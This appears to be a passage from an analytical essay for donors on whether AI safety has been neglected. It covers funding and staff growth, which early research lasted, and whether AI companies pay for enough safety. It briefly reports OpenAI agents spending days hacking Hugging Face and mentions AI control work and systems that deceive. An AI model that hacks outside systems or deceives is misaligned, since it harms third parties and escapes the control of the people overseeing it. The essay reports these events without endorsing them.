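The donor could have learned most of the relevant facts before the book came out. Chalmers had described the stigma, the 2008–09 panel had recommended some research despite its scepticism, and Looks had publicly backed Yudkowsky. These facts favour an estimate close to the original 10 percent over one near 2.6 percent. But some of the people Karnofsky knew had heard the arguments and disagreed, which is stronger evidence for a lower estimate than the indifference of people who hadn't heard them.

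The silence was therefore weak evidence that AI posed no serious danger. It was somewhat better evidence that there was little useful work to do in 2012. Researchers know which problems in their own field are ready for study, and the survey later found that many of them had such doubts. The silence was even better evidence that the institute had not made its case well. Luke Muehlhauser, then its executive director, largely accepted this after reading a draft of the critique, agreeing that Karnofsky's complaints were either correct or ones the institute had not answered clearly in writing.

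Karnofsky's mistake was to infer that experts must have strong counterarguments he had never heard. A few interviews like those of 2014 might have corrected him in 2011, though GiveWell was then small, concentrated on proven charities and had little reason to spend time on AI risk. In his account for Open Philanthropy, he said that he did not think he had been stubborn or illogical, and that only new evidence had changed his mind. He now puts less weight on a lack of expert endorsements and needs less proof before concluding that experts have not engaged with an idea. He did not consider people who still held his earlier view unreasonable. A single case cannot show how large these adjustments should be.

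## What did the later growth of AI safety show about its early neglect?

When Karnofsky changed his mind, few other large funders had looked at AI risk. Since then, hundreds of researchers, several governments and the leading AI companies have started working on it. A donor can now ask whether the people who stayed away were wrong, or whether the facts changed after they decided.

### How much the field has grown

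In 2014 the AI safety field consisted of little more than the Future of Humanity Institute and MIRI. By 2016 more than 50 organisations had AI safety programmes, according to AI Impacts' *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017). That count includes teams inside companies, but only groups that explicitly aimed to reduce the risk from machine superintelligence, so it leaves out computer scientists who worked on related problems for other reasons. The cost was roughly $300,000 per researcher.

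Later counts use different definitions. *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* puts total grants in 2024 at $111.2 million. Yet Coefficient Giving, the largest funder, reports in *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) that it alone committed $168 million in 2024 to technical safety, security and building up the field. The two figures may differ because a funder can pay out one year's commitments over several years, or because people define the field differently.

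The grantmaking platform Manifund publishes the fullest recent list, the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), which it last updated on 1 November 2026. The last two amounts in this table are sums of the bulletin's entries.

| Year | What the figure covers | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | Spending by the Future of Humanity Institute and MIRI | $1.75 million |
| 2016 | Spending on AI safety, including company teams | $6.56 million |
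| 2024 | Estimated grants by all funders | $111 million |
| 2025 | Giving by the funders Manifund lists | about $566 million |
| 2026 | Giving expected from the funders Manifund lists | about $1.85 billion |

The sums count some money twice, because funders also give through one another. The figure for 2026 is partly guesswork. It includes $250 million from the OpenAI Foundation, which by November had published no list of its grants for AI resilience, and $200 million from Longview Philanthropy, based on a target in hiring materials that Longview has since taken down. On the other hand, the list leaves out what companies and governments spend on their own safety staff. The sums show roughly 280-fold growth since 2016, but these problems make the exact multiple unreliable.

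People are even harder to count. A 2025 tally found about 1,100 full-time workers at organisations focused on AI safety, up from about 400 in 2022. Technical researchers made up 600 of the 2025 total. The tally's author estimated each organisation's staff from websites, online profiles and publications. Readers objected that the tally missed Chinese institutes and academics who don't use the label "AI safety", and that it included people at broad ethics institutes who work on other things.

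The tally counted only 85 technical safety staff at Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI. The firm Glass.ai searched public profiles for Parmy Olson's column *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* (2026) and found 373 safety staff at those three companies and Elon Musk's xAI. Its count included people who protect users' mental health, temporary fellows and outsiders who report bugs for a reward, according to Mint's reprint of the column, *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to*. Even so, Anthropic objected that its share, 119 people, was far too low because all its key teams worked on safety. OpenAI and Google DeepMind also called the estimates too low, but none of the companies supplied its own number.

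The four companies have more than 11,000 employees, so about 3 percent work on safety by Glass.ai's count. The gap between safety and development is much wider in money. AI Impacts put equity deals with AI start-ups at about $5 billion in 2016, some 760 times what the safety field spent. For 2026, Tom's Hardware reported that Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned capital spending of about $725 billion, or 390 times the giving expected from Manifund's funders. The two ratios aren't comparable, since the first omits Google's spending on its own research and the second includes data centres for ordinary cloud services. The figures show that both safety and development have grown enormously, but not that safety is catching up.

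### What later entry can prove

The new grants are evidence that AI risk is important, but not necessarily that earlier funders underrated it, because the facts may have changed since. Coefficient Giving's stated reasons for growing so fast include rapid progress in AI, agents that write software, the revenue of AI companies and its staff's experience of using AI. None of these existed in 2012. A funder who stayed out then because powerful AI seemed remote, and who entered in 2026, may not have made a mistake either time.

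Much of the growth in funding also came from early supporters giving more, rather than from new donors judging the cause for themselves. Coefficient Giving, which supplied about 72 percent of the 2025 total, is the new name of the organisation that Karnofsky persuaded in 2015. Its main donors are Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz. In 2026 Moskovitz also put $29 million into the main grant round of the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which until then had relied on Jaan Tallinn, an early donor to MIRI. There is better evidence of new judgements in the €50 million that Jan Beckers, a German technology investor, committed in September 2026, and in governments' creation of AI safety institutes, though Beckers and the governments may also have followed others.

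Public opinion is even less useful as evidence. In July 2026 a group of OpenAI's agents spent several days hacking Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In September an Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigned with a public warning. *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*, a blog post by Zvi on the reaction, cites the pollster David Shor's report that 64 percent of American voters thought it at least somewhat likely that AI could threaten humanity's survival. The hack is direct evidence about what AI agents may do, but the reaction of voters who read about it adds little.

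The field's later growth is even weaker evidence about whether the early work was useful. Suppose that in 2016 a donor held the beliefs in the second column below, and thought the field would probably grow if the risk was important, whether or not early research achieved anything. The numbers are invented.

| What might be true | Chance in 2016 | Chance of later growth if so | Chance after seeing the growth |
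|---|---|---|---|
| The risk is important and early work is useful | 20% | 60% | 30% |
| The risk is important but early work is useless | 30% | 60% | 45% |
| The risk is unimportant | 50% | 20% | 25% |

The chance that the risk is important rises from 50 to 75 percent. But the chance that early work was useful, if the risk is important, stays at 40 percent. To learn more about whether the early work was useful, the donor has to look at the work itself.

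### Which early work lasted

At the end of 2016, MIRI still had the largest technical research group, with seven research fellows and a budget of $1.75 million. AI Impacts describes MIRI's agenda as putting little emphasis on deep learning, the training of large neural networks on data. Deep learning went on to produce today's leading systems. MIRI wound down its technical programme in 2024 and turned to advocacy. Karnofsky warned in 2012 that such early theories might prove useless, and he seems to have been right about much of MIRI's mathematics.

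The strongest example on the other side came from deep learning researchers. In 2017 a team from OpenAI and DeepMind, including Paul Christiano, wanted to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, a goal that is hard to write as a formula. They showed people pairs of short clips and asked which looked more like a backflip. They then trained a second model to predict the answers and used its predictions as the robot's reward. OpenAI later used the same method to make language models follow instructions, and it became a standard step in training chatbots.

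This is a clear case of early safety research that led to a working method. It also made language models much easier to sell, so people who fear fast progress in AI may count it as a harm. They may also count some early grants as harms. The *Timeline of AI safety* records that Open Philanthropy gave $30 million to OpenAI in 2017, eight times the $3.75 million it gave to MIRI. OpenAI became one of the companies racing to build the most capable systems.

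Concern about AI also helped create companies that now compete to build it. Musk and Sam Altman founded OpenAI partly because they thought Google's purchase of DeepMind gave one company dangerous control over AI. Dario Amodei left OpenAI to co-found Anthropic, which he presented as more focused on safety. How much these companies sped up AI development depends on how soon Google and others would have built similar systems anyway, which we can't know for certain.

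If early work did speed up AI, its marginal impact may have been negative, a possibility that donors overlook when they assume that k in the formula k/R is positive. Some critics would say the same of present work. In *Do you think it would be better if no one who worked at OpenAI / Anthropic / Deepmind worked on safety?*, one commenter points out that engineers in established industries make a machine safe by first narrowing what it is for, where it will be used and who will use it. No one has done this for a chatbot that anyone may use for almost anything. On this view, safety staff who make the chatbot behave a little better may help a company sell a product that it should not have built in that form.

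Other critics think most safety research has achieved nothing, because nobody can study a superintelligence that doesn't exist. The backflip experiment is a partial answer, since it predated today's language models and its method still worked on one. But the method trains a system to do what people approve of, which doesn't guarantee safety once the system can do things people can't check.

Early funding may have mattered more for the people it trained than for the papers they wrote. Several researchers moved from MIRI, the Future of Humanity Institute and the Future of Life Institute to Google DeepMind and OpenAI, whose safety teams had only a few people in 2016. Karnofsky had hoped for an experienced community like this even if the research itself produced nothing useful. But newcomers did important work too. Redwood Research, a laboratory founded in 2021, became known for its work on AI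 control, which means preventing a system from doing harm even if its goals are bad.

The researchers who told the 2016 survey that it was too early to start had a point about some of the work. Funding for theories about systems that nobody had yet built seems to have produced few lasting methods, while research on learning from human judgements could already begin. A donor who treated "AI risk" as one cause with a single level of tractability would have missed this difference.

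### Do companies that accept the risk pay for enough safety?

According to the public-goods reply, a cause can be neglected because nobody has a selfish reason to pay for it. This was hard to test on AI risk while most people in the industry ignored or doubted the danger. Now the heads of leading AI companies say the danger is serious, so their behaviour can show whether believing in it is enough to make them act.

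Some safety measures benefit the company that takes them. Lazzaro (2024) reported in Fortune that growing distrust of OpenAI might be helping rivals such as Anthropic attract researchers. In *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, Rob Wiblin argues that companies respond to criticism partly because they fear that staff will come to see them as the bad guys and leave. A company also suffers some of the harm when its own system causes a scandal. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI announced that it had paused part of its training for two weeks, without waiting for its rivals to do the same.

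A long pause to prevent a catastrophe is different, because the company that pauses loses revenue while everyone shares the benefit. Imagine four equally advanced companies. If all of them paused for six months, each would lose 3 in delayed revenue and gain 5 from a lower risk of disaster. If one paused alone, it would lose 10 as customers left and gain only 1, because the other three would continue. None would pause alone, although all would be better off if they paused together. A company with a long lead has more reason to pause alone, since its customers have no equally good alternative and its own work is the main source of the risk.

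Anthropic's conduct fits this example well. It had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but in February 2026 it dropped the pledge from its Responsible Scaling Policy, the rules it sets for itself. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, and that it had made the change to avoid slowing development. An altruistic company could reason this way, because a pause that hands the lead to a less careful rival may make a disaster more likely, but a company that only wanted revenue could give the same reason.

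By the summer, people in the industry were looking for a way to slow down together. A July letter from employees was titled *Pacing the Frontier*, and in September Amodei published an essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed that companies let outside evaluators work inside them, that the industry coordinate its pace, and that countries cooperate. Anthropic immediately committed to the evaluators, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. A company can take that step with little disadvantage even if its rivals refuse, but coordinating the pace works only if the others join in. Zvi noted in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken* that stronger competition from Google and Meta might make this harder.

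Some people think a slowdown is unnecessary. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, implied in September that the industry as a whole did not need one, and pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety and security concerns. If each company can be trusted to stop when its own system is dangerous, companies have less need to coordinate. Other sceptics doubt that present methods can lead to superintelligence, because the systems learn inefficiently and cannot identify which abilities they lack. If these sceptics are right, companies that spend little on preventing an AI takeover are not free-riding, because there is little to prevent.

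Competition does not explain everything the companies do. The Decoder's *xAI's founder exodus reportedly tied to safety concerns* quotes former xAI employees who complained that the company did no safety work, including one who said that Musk regarded safety measures as censorship. Musk had paid for research on AI risk, so he knew about it. If the former employee is right, Musk disagreed about what safety requires, and a treaty with other companies would not have changed his mind.

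Anthropic's approach to legislation is a harder test. A company that would like to be more careful but fears its rivals should welcome a law that binds them all. Yet Wiblin describes a draft federal bill, which Anthropic had circulated privately, under which the American government could halt the training of a dangerous model only with great difficulty:

- The Commerce Secretary would personally have to approve a detailed case and take it to one court in Washington.
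- The government would have to show an imminent risk, explain how the model could cause a catastrophe, and prove that no milder measure would work.
- An order would lapse after 45 days unless the government proved its case again.

The draft would also have stopped American states from requiring companies to publish safety plans or report incidents. Anthropic may have feared, reasonably, that officials would abuse a stronger power. But fear of competitors does not explain why the brake should be so hard to use, because it would apply to those competitors too.

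Some staff blame the companies' culture. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned in October 2026 and said the companies were not being nearly careful enough. According to Zvi, Robinson was not especially worried about human extinction, and thought OpenAI handled even ordinary risks badly. Scripps News' *AI safety shake-up* reports that the head of Anthropic's safeguards research, who had resigned in February, found it difficult to make sure the company's principles guided what it did. People who resign are probably more critical than those who stay, but they also know things that outsiders don't.

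The evidence therefore partly supports the public-goods reply. As it predicts, companies that accept the risk still hesitate to pay for safety that mainly benefits others. But competition does not explain every shortfall, and a donor who assumed it did would overestimate what an agreement between the companies could achieve.

### Is AI risk still neglected?

People who say that AI risk is no longer neglected point to the companies, universities and governments that now take it seriously. If "neglected" means that few resources go to a problem, they are largely right. On 80,000 Hours' scale, where a higher score means more neglected, the field's 2016 spending would score about 8 out of 12. The giving expected in 2026 would score between 3 and 4, even without counting the companies' own safety budgets.

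People who still call AI safety neglected usually mean that it gets less than it should. They compare the 1,100 people in the 2025 tally with the roughly 690,900 who worked in green jobs in Britain alone in 2023. Such comparisons are weak evidence, because problems need very different amounts of labour. Newton worked out the law of gravitation more or less alone, while the Apollo programme employed about 400,000 people.

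Some kinds of AI safety work are more crowded than others. Training programmes for AI safety researchers expect 2,000 to 2,500 graduates in 2026, and many accept fewer than 3 percent of applicants. Yet organisations struggle to find experienced managers, or senior researchers who can supervise these beginners. AI companies and their allies spent $105 million on US federal lobbying in 2025, while the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety spent $310,000. Other groups also lobby for safety, so the true gap is smaller, but it is probably still large. Wiblin makes a similar case for the work of journalists, advocates and employees who hold companies to account. He thinks this work has achieved a lot for the modest effort so far.

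Small AI safety projects can be short of money even when large funders have plenty. Coefficient Giving says that it has more promising projects than people to work on them, and that staff time is the main limit on its impact. In 2026, grantmaking.ai, a small programme run under Manifund, received 581 applications. Reviewers endorsed 91, and the programme's $1 million went to 33. An extra donor would add little by giving to a funder that lacks the time to spend the money, but might do well by examining small projects that the large funders never reach.

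AI safety may receive more money, since many donors own shares in AI companies. *AI safety philanthropic capital* (Chuzeville, 2026) starts from Nan Ransohoff's estimate that new philanthropic wealth could support between $37 billion and $100 billion of giving a year. If AI safety received 5 percent of the lower figure, that would equal everything Manifund's funders expect to give in 2026. Nobody knows how much will arrive, but Coefficient Giving argues that a dollar today is worth more than a dollar in two years, because organisations need time to hire and plan.

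Under logarithmic returns, 280 times the spending means that k must have risen 280-fold for the next dollar to do as much good as it did in 2016. Part of that rise could come from timing. Karnofsky gave transformative AI at least a 10 percent chance of arriving within 20 years, so even if its arrival were now certain, this would raise k at most tenfold. Tractability would have to have risen at least 28-fold to make up the rest, for example because researchers can now experiment on systems that plan, deceive and break into computers. If returns instead follow a square-root curve, as they may in a young field, marginal impact has fallen only about 17-fold for a given k. With the same tenfold gain from timing, tractability would then need to have risen only 1.7-fold.

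The first of these improvements is hard to believe and the second is easy, so a donor can't tell from the budgets alone whether AI risk work has become a worse buy. Even if it has, it may still be better than the alternatives. Coefficient Giving is also increasing its grants for global health and farm animals, so it apparently doesn't think AI safety should get all of its money. If it has divided that money well, its next dollar does about as much good in each of these causes, and a donor who shares its values gains little by choosing between them according to how crowded they are.
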